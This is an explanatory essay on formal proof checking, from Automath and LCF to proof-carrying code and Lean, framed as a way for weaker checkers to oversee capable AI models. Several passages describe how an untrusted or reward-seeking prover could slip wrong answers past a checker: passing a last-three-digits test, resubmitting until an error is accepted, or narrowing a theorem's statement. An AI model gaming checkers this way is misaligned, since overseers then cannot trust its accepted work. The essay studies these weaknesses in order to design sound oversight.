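# What formal proof checking teaches about making AI reasoning verifiable by weaker checkers

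## Why checking can be easier than finding, and what a weaker checker needs

In formal proof checking, a computer program tests whether every step of an argument follows fixed rules of logic. A mathematician, another program or an AI model supplies the argument, and the checking program only has to accept or reject it. Computer scientists and mathematicians have built such programs since the late 1960s, at first for textbook mathematics and later also for chip designs, compilers and theorems whose proofs had exhausted human referees.

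Overseeing AI models raises a similar problem. A capable model answers a hard question and sets out its reasoning, and an overseer who is slower or knows less about the subject must decide whether to rely on the answer. The overseer is often a smaller model, since people cannot read everything that large models write. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this situation at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They had a large language model write solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller one judge them. They call solutions legible to a checker if it accepts the right ones and rejects wrong ones that look similar.

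Any such scheme requires that judging an answer take less work, or less skill, than producing it. This is plainly true of some tasks, and factorisation is the clearest example.

### One multiplication against 2,700 core-years

The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Finding them by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 23 divisions, but confirming them takes one multiplication.

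The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as the numbers grow. In *Factorization of RSA-250*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) announced the two factors of a 250-digit number after a computation that would take one processor core roughly 2,700 years. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the factors. Each has 125 digits, so the method taught in school takes 15,625 single-digit products and a long addition, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second. RSA-250 is one of the challenge numbers that the company RSA published in 1991. Each is the product of two secret primes, and RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering such primes.

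Someone checking a factorization needs to know very little about where the factors came from. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on the social network X and wrote that it divides RSA-260, but explained almost nothing. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reports Lu's remark about "good old paper and pencil" and guesses that he had sampled primes at random, which cannot be right, since there are about 3 × 10^127 primes of that length. Anyone could still check Lu's claim by doing the division. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Anthropic's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), consists of one sentence and three numbers, which is enough to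 check the result.

The division confirms only that the number is a divisor. Checking whether it is prime takes a separate test, though fast ones exist. No one has proved that factoring must be slow. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. If somebody found a fast way to factor, finding the factors would become fast too, and confirming them would still take one multiplication. A weak checker needs a check that takes little computation, however hard or easy the search is.

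In computer science, a certificate is data that lets a checker confirm an answer without finding it again. A number's factors are a certificate, and so is a completed Sudoku grid. *RLVE* (2025), a study of training tasks for language models, includes a Sudoku program that blanks out cells in a finished grid and checks answers against the puzzle's rules, so it never has to solve a puzzle. Another program picks a function, differentiates it, gives the model the derivative to integrate, and compares the answer with the original function.

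Long deductions work the same way. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a deduction as a path in which each intermediate conclusion is a stopping point and each valid inference is a move to the next. Finding a proof means finding a whole path that ends at the goal. If ten moves are available at every point and the proof has 1,000 steps, there are 10^1000 candidate paths. A checker who is given a path only has to confirm, one move at a time, that the rules permit each of its 1,000 moves.

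Questions of fact are different, although people often describe them in the same words. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap between generating and verifying from a factual gap, in which models recognise a correct name more readily than they recall it. The factual gap concerns the model's memory and doesn't help a weaker checker. If a model names the winner of an obscure election, a checker who never knew the result can't confirm it from the name alone.

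It is less clear than some evidence suggests how far the asymmetry holds when language models check ordinary mathematical writing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve open-ended problems in frontier mathematics and then judge each step of their own solutions, with human annotators deciding which steps were right. Every model agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because it would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right. The comparison therefore shows that the models did better than blanket approval, but not how many wrong steps they approved.

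### Statement, argument, checker and trusted base

The statement is the exact claim being checked, here that this 130-digit number divides RSA-260. The prover is the person, program or model that supplies an argument, which is whatever it offers to support the statement. The checker is the program, person or weaker model that accepts or rejects the argument. The trusted base is everything that must be right for acceptance to mean that the statement is true. For RSA-260, that is the division routine, the computer that runs it, and the typed copy of RSA-260. It doesn't include Lu or his software.

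A checker cannot correct a badly specified problem. Suppose the challenge had asked for two whole numbers whose product is RSA-260. A prover could answer with 1 and RSA-260, and even a faultless checker would accept. Whoever writes the challenge has to rule out that answer by requiring both numbers to be greater than 1.

A checker has soundness if it never accepts an argument for a false statement. It has completeness if every true statement of the relevant kind has some argument that it will accept. A checker that rejected everything would be perfectly sound, so one needs both. Kirchner and colleagues write the two conditions for a prover π, which receives a problem x and returns a solution π(x), and a checker v, which returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject:

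- Completeness: for every x, the solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same family of models and every x, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness here requires the helpful prover to find an acceptable argument, so it isn't enough that one exists. Soundness must hold for every prover in the family, including one that tries to deceive.

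A checker has to reject wrong answers chosen to pass it, as well as accidental errors. Suppose a checker for RSA-260 multiplies two proposed factors and compares only the last three digits of the product with those of RSA-260, which are 199. It would accept the true factors, which the blog post *New RSA number factored* (2026) gives in full, because they end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 = 220,199. It would also catch nearly all accidental errors, since two numbers picked at random would pass about once in 2,500 tries. That rate doesn't apply to a prover with access to the test, which can pass every time by giving any number ending in 581 and any number ending in 379.

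This matters even if the prover is not malicious. If developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its work, training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including the errors it overlooks. Repeated attempts can also get errors past the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one flawed argument in a hundred, and the model produces only flawed arguments on a particular question. If the checker's errors are independent and the model submits 500 attempts, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent.

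Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor models will meet the strict conditions on informal text. They settle for a checker that accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and few of the incorrect ones that a limited search finds. It helps to measure these two rates separately, because a checker that accepts too many incorrect solutions can still have high accuracy if most of the solutions it is given are correct. *Variation in Verification* (2025) measures them separately while varying the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the generator and verifier.

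### A formal proof in four lines

In a formal proof, every step applies a fixed rule, and a program can check that it does. A small example needs only two rules. And-elimination lets us infer X from "X and Y", and likewise Y. Modus ponens lets us infer Y from "if X then Y" together with X. The statement to prove has the premises "n > 0 and 4 divides n" and "if 4 divides n, then 2 divides n", and the conclusion "2 divides n".

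| Line | Formula | Reason given | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n > 0 and 4 divides n | premise | Looks for the formula among the premises of the statement and finds it |
| 2 | if 4 divides n, then 2 divides n | premise | Does the same |
| 3 | 4 divides n | and-elimination, line 1 | Splits line 1 at "and" and compares the second half with line 3, symbol by symbol |
| 4 | 2 divides n | modus ponens, lines 2 and 3 | Confirms that line 2 has the form "if X then Y", that X matches line 3 and that Y matches line 4 |

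Finally the checker compares line 4 with the conclusion in the statement, and accepts.

The checker never uses the meaning of "divides". Suppose a prover started from "2 divides n" and inferred "4 divides n", citing line 2 and modus ponens. The inference fails for n = 6, but a hurried reader might miss the error. The checker rejects the line because it finds "2 divides n" where the rule requires "4 divides n". If the second premise instead read "if 4 divides n, then 5 divides n", the checker would accept a proof that 5 divides n, and it would be right to, because the conclusion follows from the premises. Somebody still has to read the premises, which are part of the statement being proved.

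A textbook would say, "Since n is a positive multiple of 4, it is even." This is correct and much easier to take in, but the reader has to supply the fact in line 2 and know that "even" means "divisible by 2". Anyone can do that here, but in a research paper, a step the author calls clear may take an expert a week to check, and sometimes it is false.

A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can be looser still. For example, a model might write, "n is a multiple of 4, so try 4, 8 and 12. Those are all even, so n is even." The conclusion is true, but the three examples do not prove it. A checker would first have to decide whether they are the argument, an illustration or a false start. The text also might not show how the model actually reached its answer.

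People don't write long proofs in the style of the table. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light, a person or a model writes larger steps and the software works out the small ones. Only one part of the software, the kernel, can accept or reject a proof. The parts that search for steps can be large and buggy, because a sound kernel rejects any invalid step they produce.

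People disagree about how much of a proof the software should write down. In *What is a formal proof?*, a 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, the mathematician Andrej Bauer defines a formal proof as the complete tree of rule applications, but points out that Coq never stores one. Its files leave out large parts of the reasoning about equality, and the checker rebuilds them each time it runs. Günter Rote objected in the comments that he did not want to trust any single piece of software. One of his students had typed an inequality into the algebra program Mathematica, received the answer "True", and offered this as a proof for his thesis. Accepting it would have meant trusting all of Mathematica. Rote wanted every system to output a record of elementary steps that a small independent program can check, a requirement known as de Bruijn's criterion. Bauer replied that a second,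 independently written proof-checking kernel would add more confidence than a complete record.

Bauer also held that mathematics is cooperative, and that people deal easily with mistakes and give up on a correspondent who wastes their time. He made an exception for adversarial settings, which have different design requirements. Checking the work of a model trained to win acceptance is an adversarial setting.

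### Claims that have no formal statement

A checker can apply rules only to claims that somebody has made precise. These include theorems and, once someone has defined the terms, claims that a program never writes outside its own memory or that a timetable breaks none of a list of constraints. Much of what people ask models is not precise in this way, such as whether a trial supports the use of a drug, whether a plan will hold up if a supplier fails, or whether an applicant is honest. Parts of such reasoning can still be formalised. Given "if the trial was unblinded, its result is unreliable" and "the trial was unblinded", a checker can confirm that "its result is unreliable" follows by modus ponens. Any remaining doubt is about the two premises, which the checker cannot assess.

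For some tasks that fall between theorems and judgements, a person could write down what counts as a right answer, or have a model do it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models in this role. Models often judge a given answer well but omit acceptable answers when they have to list them all. In programming tasks, the tests they write reject correct alternatives, most often because the model invented a requirement that was not in the task. A prover trained against such tests would learn to satisfy the invented requirement. An overseer who lets a model write the statement of what counts as right adds that model to the trusted base, even if the program that checks the argument is small and reliable.

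## Automath and LCF, two ways to keep the trusted program small

The idea of letting a small program decide whether to accept a proof goes back to two projects of around 1970. At Eindhoven, N.G. de Bruijn designed Automath, a language in which proofs are written out in full so that a short program can check them. Robin Milner, first at Stanford and then at Edinburgh, built LCF, which discards its proofs but can create theorems only by applying rules of logic. Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light all use ideas from one or both.

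### Automath: a proof has a type

De Bruijn's *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* compares a program that finds proofs to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics, and a program that checks proofs to a student, who is "supposed to digest whatever is served to him". Automath only checked proofs. According to Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, it had no automation, so its users had to write out every detail.

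Automath attaches a type to every expression, much as programming languages do. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". De Bruijn also gave each proof a type, which is the statement it proves. To check a proof, the program works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. Logicians usually call this idea "propositions as types", but De Bruijn thought the name unfortunate and preferred "proofs as objects".

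On this view a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Consider the statement "A implies (B implies A)". Its proof has to take a proof of A and return a second function, which takes a proof of B and returns a proof of A. The second function can simply hand back the proof of A that came in at the start. In modern notation the whole proof is

λa:A. λb:B. a

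where "λa:A." means "given a proof a of A". The checker needs two rules. A variable has the type written beside it where it first appears. And if t has type Y whenever x has type X, then λx:X. t has type "X implies Y". The check goes as follows:

1. The checker reads λa:A, notes that a has type A, and moves on to λb:B. a.
2. It reads λb:B, notes that b has type B, and moves on to a.
3. It looks up a in its notes and finds the type A.
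4. Since b has type B and the body has type A, λb:B. a has type "B implies A".
5. Since a has type A, the whole term has type "A implies (B implies A)".
6. This matches the statement symbol for symbol, so the checker accepts.

If the term had ended in b, the checker would have derived "A implies (B implies B)". That is also true, but it isn't the statement being proved, so the checker would have rejected the term.

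Modus ponens needs one more rule: if f has type "X implies Y" and u has type X, then f applied to u has type Y. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2025) writes out Lean's typing rules, which include versions of these.

Theorems about numbers work the same way. De Bruijn's example is a theorem that if x is a real number and p(x) > 3, then q(x) < 5. To apply it to a + b, the user supplies a + b and a reference to an earlier proof that p(a + b) > 3. The checker confirms that a + b has the type "real number" and that the cited proof has the statement p(a + b) > 3 as its type. It handles numbers and proofs in the same way, which helps keep the checker short.

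De Bruijn's criterion originates in this design. Barendregt and Wiedijk write that a system meets it by "satisfying the possibility of independent checking by a small program". They observe that a proof may run to several megabytes, while the program that verifies it can be small enough for a mathematician to inspect.

In the 1970s L.S. van Benthem Jutting tested Automath on a whole book, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which builds up the number systems as far as the complex numbers. He followed Landau in every detail, and the system accepted all of it. In 2002 Freek Wiedijk published a new Automath checker in C. *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber, 2021) reports that this checker has 3,048 lines and can verify Jutting's proofs, which he wrote for the earlier software.

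### LCF: only the rules can create a theorem

Milner came to interactive proof after writing an automatic prover at Swansea, which left him "shattered with the difficulty of doing anything interesting" (Gordon, 2015, *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*). In his first LCF system, at Stanford in 1972, the user split a goal into smaller goals with a fixed set of commands, and the computer stored the growing proof in memory. This memory held 196,608 words of 36 bits, a little under one megabyte, so Jutting's 736-kilobyte Landau text would have filled more than four fifths of it.

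At Edinburgh, Milner decided that the system should carry out the steps of a proof but store only the theorem. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room. The preface to the 1979 book on the system, quoted in Paulson's *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (2012), gives the practical reason: "large proofs tended to clog up the working space".

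Without stored proofs, LCF needs another way to guarantee that every formula recorded as a theorem was actually proved. Milner designed a programming language, ML, to provide that guarantee. ML lets a programmer define a data type whose values only a few chosen functions can create. LCF has such a type for theorems, called thm, and the chosen functions are the axioms and inference rules. The function for modus ponens takes two theorems, checks that they have the forms "X implies Y" and X, and returns Y as a new theorem. Given anything else, it raises an error. ML's type checker rejects any other code that tries to build a theorem directly.

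An LCF-style system can prove "A implies (B implies A)" with three calls:

1. *assume A* returns the theorem "A, on the assumption A".
2. *discharge B* turns this into "B implies A, on the assumption A".
3. *discharge A* turns this into "A implies (B implies A)", with no assumptions left.

The two discharge calls serve the same purpose as the two λs in the Automath-style term. Afterwards the computer can reuse the memory that held the intermediate theorems, and the final theorem contains no record of how the system derived it.

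### A faulty search procedure cannot forge a theorem

Milner also wanted users to write their own search procedures, which he called tactics. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a function called a validation. Once the user has proved the subgoals, the validation should combine the resulting theorems into one that proves the goal. For the goal "X and Y", a correct tactic returns the subgoals X and Y, and its validation applies the rule that joins two theorems with "and".

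Suppose a user writes a faulty tactic that returns only the subgoal X. The user proves X, and the validation then has to produce "X and Y", but the joining rule also needs a theorem Y, which doesn't exist yet. The validation can raise an error or return some other theorem, such as X. It can return "X and Y" only if it finds a real proof of Y. A tactic can also run forever, or it can give up and let the user's program try another. None of these failures creates a false theorem. Users of the Stanford system had no such protection and had to trust that its built-in commands split goals correctly.

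A faulty tactic might still produce a true theorem that differs from the goal, so the system has to compare the two. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching system in which the proof session, not the tactic, stores the original goal. When the user declares the proof finished, an independent checker tests the complete proof against that goal.

Many later systems combined the two designs. In the 1980s the developers of Rocq adopted Milner's tactics but changed the validations to return proofs instead of only theorems. According to the Rocq manual, tactics build up a proof term and the kernel then checks its type. The manual calls this separation between a small kernel and everything else the "de Bruijn criterion". HOL Light, which follows LCF, has that separation too, but Barendregt and Wiedijk's definition also requires that an outsider be able to check the proof with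 another program.

Neither design helps if one of the rules is wrong. Early versions of HOL, a descendant of LCF, let users introduce a constant c as a name for any closed expression. Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones each noticed that this was unsound. For example, the expression "any two elements of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type, is true of a type with one element and false of the whole numbers. If c named this expression, a user could prove both that c is true and that c is false, because the name c doesn't mention α. The protected type worked as designed but couldn't prevent this, because every false theorem came from an official rule. The developers added a condition that rules out such definitions and commissioned Andrew Pitts to prove the definition rules safe.

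### Storage, rechecking and kernel size

An Automath-style system stores the whole proof, so anyone with the file and a description of the rules can write a program to check it. An LCF-style system stores the theorem and usually a script of the commands that produced it. An outsider can rerun the script on a copy of the system, but has to trust the system's kernel and the ML compiler.

The memory shortage that limited the size of proofs at Stanford has eased, though proofs have grown too. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean proof checkers, uses a 5.9-gigabyte export of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In late November 2026, Lean's official checker needed about 34 minutes of processor time and 9.9 gigabytes of memory to check it. The fastest of the 36 entries took 63 seconds and 5 gigabytes, so a good laptop could run it.

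Kernels vary surprisingly widely in size for programs that do similar work. Färber counted the lines of several, excluding comments and blank lines. The figures for Lean are rougher and come from *Trusted codebase size*, a discussion that Dvořák (2025) started. Floris van Doorn replied with estimates, and put a question mark after the one for Lean's own kernel.

| Program | What it checks | Lines of code |
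|---|---|---|
| mmverify.py | Metamath proofs (whole program) | 308 |
| HOL Light kernel | each inference as it happens, LCF style | 396 |
| Kontroli kernel | proof terms in the format of Dedukti, a checker meant to serve many proof assistants | 642 |
| aut | Automath texts (whole program) | 3,048 |
| Dedukti kernel | proof terms in its own format | 3,470 |
| lean4lean, nanoda | exported Lean proofs | about 6,000 to 8,000 |
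| Lean's own code | Lean proof terms | perhaps 20,000 |

A checker's line count can understate how much its users have to trust. HOL Light has another 2,753 lines that extend the syntax of its programming language, and an error there could make a formula mean something other than what the reader thinks. The smallest checker in Färber's survey has only 98 lines, but it is written in λProlog, a language with proof search built in. Chihani, Miller and Renaud acknowledge in *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic* that trusting such a checker also means trusting the λProlog implementation, its compiler and the hardware.

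### The de Bruijn factor

A formal proof is longer than the ordinary text it translates. De Bruijn guessed that Automath texts might be 10 or 20 times as long as careful mathematical prose, but thought the ratio would stay constant through a book. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk named the ratio after de Bruijn and measured it for three texts. He also compared the files after compression, since long symbol names add length without adding content. Two of the translations are in Mizar, a proof assistant whose language resembles ordinary mathematical writing.

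| Original text | Formal language | Original | Formal | Factor | Factor after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's textbook | Automath | 189 KB | 736 KB | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Part of a paper on finite topology | Mizar | 7.7 KB | 35.3 KB | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices | Mizar | 11.7 KB | 78.4 KB | 6.7 | 4.1 |

A factor of about four is surprisingly low, particularly for Automath, where users had to spell everything out. It is low partly because Landau left few gaps to fill. Mizar fills in more steps by itself, but the texts translated into it also left more out. The factor covers only what people write. When the software expands a short command into many small steps, the proof that the kernel checks can be far longer. The work can also grow by more than a factor of four. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising a textbook page took a working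 week, ten times as long as writing it.

### Whether to keep the proofs

De Bruijn disliked programs that report success and throw the proof away. He called them "black box systems" and thought them "slightly against the ethical principles of justification". Lawrence Paulson, who worked on LCF in the 1980s and later created Isabelle, disagrees. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false theorem that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. In July 2026, both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

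Paulson also argues that systems with stored proofs tend to have larger kernels. Lean and Rocq build recursive data types into the kernel, and people have found errors in that code. HOL Light and Isabelle construct such types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. He calls this "honest toil", after Bertrand Russell, and admits that it is hard labour. Lean's history partly supports his argument. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness error in the kernel of Lean 3. Lean 4 added features such as nested data types and fast arithmetic on large numbers, and these introduced some errors.

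This is good evidence for keeping the logic simple, but a system with a small set of rules can also store its proofs. Metamath stores every step, and the smallest checker in the table above is a Metamath verifier. LCF-style systems can also record their steps when needed. Färber notes, for example, that Metamath can import proofs from HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle.

The best reason to store proofs is that the reader may not trust the author. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, grants that somebody "who absolutely distrusts" a stored proof can check it with their own program, whereas a sceptic about an LCF system has to trust its kernel. Rerunning a script also means running the author's code. The protected type prevents that code from forging a theorem, but not from deleting files or changing how formulas appear on the screen. Paulson mentions tampering with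 the display and says that defending against it smacks of paranoia. That may well be true among colleagues, but the precaution is sensible when the author is a model trained to win acceptance.

Lean has a tool for this situation called Comparator. As the Lean reference manual explains, it builds the untrusted proof inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where malicious code can do no damage, and exports the finished proof term. Because the proof can be exported, Comparator can then replay it through Lean's kernel outside the sandbox and compare the theorem with a statement the reader supplied.

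### A model as an untrusted tactic

An overseer can treat a language model much as LCF treats a tactic. A small program keeps a list of established claims, which at first contains only the premises. The model can request certain moves, such as applying modus ponens to claims 3 and 5 or multiplying two numbers on the list. The program either makes the move itself and adds the result, or rejects the request. Between requests the model can guess, run thousands of searches or query other models, but only the program can add a claim to the list. The overseer has to read the premises, the conclusion and the code for the moves, but doesn't have to follow how the model chose them.

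If the program also saves the moves, a second overseer can check them later with different software and without access to the model. This is worth doing whenever the people who rely on an answer didn't run the model.

The protection lasts only as long as every move has a definite test. A move called "conclude what the evidence supports" would let the model add almost anything. People will want to allow broader moves because narrow ones are slow. Gordon describes a debate of at least twenty years over whether LCF's security is worth the loss of speed. Rival systems such as PVS had powerful built-in procedures that could prove theorems with less human effort, but users had to trust those procedures as well as the basic rules.

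## Proof-carrying code, where the supplier of a program must prove it safe

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, used proof checking to decide whether a computer should run a program from an untrusted source. The kernel, or core, of an operating system can work faster if it lets users install small programs inside it, but a faulty or hostile program could overwrite the kernel's memory. The usual defences were to interpret the program, which was slow, insert tests into it, or accept only the output of a trusted compiler. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed instead that the supplier attach a formal proof that the program is safe. They called the combination proof-carrying code.

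### The receiver writes the policy, the supplier writes the proof

The scheme has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition, which lists what a program may assume when it starts, a method for computing the condition under which any given program is safe, and the rules of logic that proofs may use.
2. The supplier computes this condition for its own program and proves that it follows from the precondition.
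3. The supplier sends the machine code and the proof together.
4. The receiver computes the condition again, from the machine code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes it.
5. If the proof passes, the receiver runs the program at full speed as often as it likes, without further safety checks.

Because of step 4, the receiver never relies on the supplier to state what must be proved. If someone alters the code on the way, its condition will usually change and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered code is safe too. A digital signature, by contrast, shows where a program came from but not whether it is safe, since a reputable company can sign an unsafe program.

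### Proving that a read stays inside the packet

Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that inspect each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. When a filter starts, one of the processor's storage slots, r1, holds the packet's address, and another, r2, holds its length in bytes. The precondition guarantees that r2 is at least 64, the minimum for an Ethernet packet, and that the filter may read at address r1 + i whenever i is a multiple of 8 and 0 ≤ i < r2.

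Consider a program with two instructions:

1. LDQ r4, 8(r1), which loads the eight bytes at address r1 + 8 into r4
2. RET, which returns

The receiver's verification-condition generator, the program that computes the safety condition, starts at the end and works backwards. Returning is harmless, so RET contributes only "true". A load is safe only if its address is readable, so the first instruction contributes "the program may read at r1 + 8". The supplier has to prove this from the precondition, for all possible contents of the slots and the memory:

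| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | for every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and 8 divides i, the program may read at r1 + i | precondition |
| 2 | r2 ≥ 64 | precondition |
| 3 | 0 ≤ 8 < r2 | arithmetic, line 2 |
| 4 | 8 divides 8 | arithmetic |
| 5 | the program may read at r1 + 8 | line 1 with i = 8, lines 3 and 4 |

If the program read at offset 72 instead, the supplier would need to prove 72 < r2. That doesn't follow from r2 ≥ 64, because a packet could have 70 bytes. So long as the rules are sound, no proof exists, and the receiver will reject any the supplier sends. The supplier can repair the program by adding a test that skips the load when the packet has 72 bytes or fewer. The generator produces a separate condition for each outcome of a test, and each condition assumes its outcome. For the load, the condition becomes "if r2 > 72, the program may read at r1 + 72", which the supplier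 can prove.

The rules of arithmetic must match how the machine computes. A slot holds 64 bits, so a sum that reaches 2^64 wraps around to a small number. In school algebra, (a + b) − b can always be replaced by a, but Necula and Lee's rule also requires a proof that a lies between 0 and 2^64 − 1.

The supplier must state an invariant for each loop, a claim that holds at the start of every pass, because a generator working backwards through the loop would otherwise never finish. For a loop that reads through a packet, the invariant might be "the current offset is a multiple of 8 and less than r2". The receiver's program can then treat one pass through the loop as a short program without loops, and require a proof that the invariant holds before the first pass and still holds after each one. The receiver doesn't have to trust the invariant, since a false one leads to a condition that nobody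 can prove. Necula and Lee's software couldn't find invariants automatically, so they wrote theirs by hand.

### Four packet filters

The main experiment used four filters without loops, written by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha processor.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
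| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they describe as "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Finding a proof, which was the supplier's job, thus took thousands of times as long as checking it.

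They then timed the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at their university. The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster than the standard method at the time, which was to interpret each filter and test every memory access. They also ran about 25 per cent faster than filters with inserted tests, even though Necula and Lee had relaxed the safety rules for the latter, letting them read a whole 2,048-byte block whatever the size of the packet. The proof-carrying filters were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a safe programming language.

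Checking the proof delays the start, so these gains take a while to appear. The TCP filter made up for the delay after 1,200 packets compared with interpretation, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with inserted tests. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

Proof-carrying code also worked for a routine with a loop, which computes the checksum of a packet header in 39 instructions. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds.

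These programs are very small, and the policy requires little of them. It covers memory, reserved slots and termination, but not whether a filter accepts the right packets, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass.

### Fewer trusted lines or shorter proofs

Necula and his colleagues later extended the method to Java programs of up to 100,000 lines, and the trusted base grew too. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, counted about 26,000 trusted lines in the Java system, 23,000 of them in the condition generator. The trusted lines also included rules about Java's types, one of which other researchers had found unsound.

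Andrew Appel, at Princeton, set out to make the trusted base as small as possible. His version, foundational proof-carrying code, has no condition generator. The receiver supplies a definition of what each processor instruction does, and the supplier proves from this definition that the program never takes an illegal step. The supplier must also prove any rule about types before using it, so the receiver doesn't have to take the rule on trust.

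*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) presents a checker for this scheme written in 803 lines of C. More than half of those lines read the specification from text, and only 167 do the central work of checking types and comparing terms. The compiled checker has about 3,900 instructions, so someone who suspected the C compiler of tampering could read them all, though it would be tedious.

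The receiver must also trust 1,865 lines of specification because, as Appel and colleagues put it, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." The specification brings the total to 2,668 lines, so the logic and the statement to be proved make up about 70 per cent of the trusted base. Most of the specification describes the Sparc processor, and just 105 lines define safety.

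Keeping the trusted base small made the proofs much larger. Wu and colleagues report that a safety proof could be 1,000 times the size of the program, while Necula's earlier proofs were about four times the size of the program.

Necula and Rahul (2001), in *Oracle-based checking of untrusted software*, had meanwhile taken the opposite approach and had the receiver's checker search for the proof itself, with hints from the supplier. Suppose the policy has two rules for showing that an address is readable, one for addresses in the packet and one for addresses in a scratch area where the filter stores its own data. To prove line 5 of the table above, the checker has to pick one of these rules, and a single bit from the supplier indicates which. Where only one rule applies, the checker needs no hint. The whole string of bits is called an oracle. A wrong bit leads the checker to a rule that doesn't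 work, and it rejects the program. No string can make the checker accept an unsafe program, provided that the rules and the checker are sound.

On average, the oracles for Java programs were 12 per cent of the size of the code and 30 times smaller than the earlier proofs. Wu and colleagues note that these oracle sizes exclude the Java class files, which travel with the code and describe the types of its procedures. The oracle method also needs a more complex checker. The search program takes about 800 lines, and the receiver still has to trust the rules that the program uses.

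Wu and colleagues combined the two approaches. The supplier first sends a set of search rules with full proofs that they are sound. The receiver checks these large proofs once, then uses the rules to check many programs, each with only a small amount of evidence. This added 366 lines to Appel's trusted base, a worthwhile addition given how little evidence each program then needs. Designers of certificates for SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical formulas, face the same choice between long proofs and complicated checkers.

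An overseer could apply this to a model's reasoning. If a model uses the same kind of argument hundreds of times, it can prove once that the argument is valid, then cite it as a rule each time and specify what the rule applies to.

### Programs that AI models deliver with proofs

For a long time, proving anything about a program took too much work for most suppliers. AI models have greatly reduced that work. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and prove it correct. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes the project, lean-zip, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude had no special training in theorem proving and worked with little human guidance. It wrote a readable version of the library, ran the existing tests on it and then proved theorems about it. *My Lean 4 Experience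 and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about 660 sessions with the model.

The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1,024^3 bytes, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. The size limit isn't part of the zlib format. According to de Moura, Claude chose a limit that was enough to complete the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. The limit does little harm here, but a supplier who can narrow the statement until the proof works is setting part of the policy.

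Even without the limit, the theorem alone would leave much unproved. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only files this compressor produced, and an attacker will send other files.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an April 2026 test of lean-zip against such files. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking model, Claude, wouldn't know the code had been verified. Claude then attacked the program with fuzzers, tools that run a program on vast numbers of altered inputs. In about 105 million runs it found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. A 156-byte archive with a false size field could trigger either one.

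One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. This code requests as much memory as the file specifies, so a tiny file that specifies several exabytes crashes the program.

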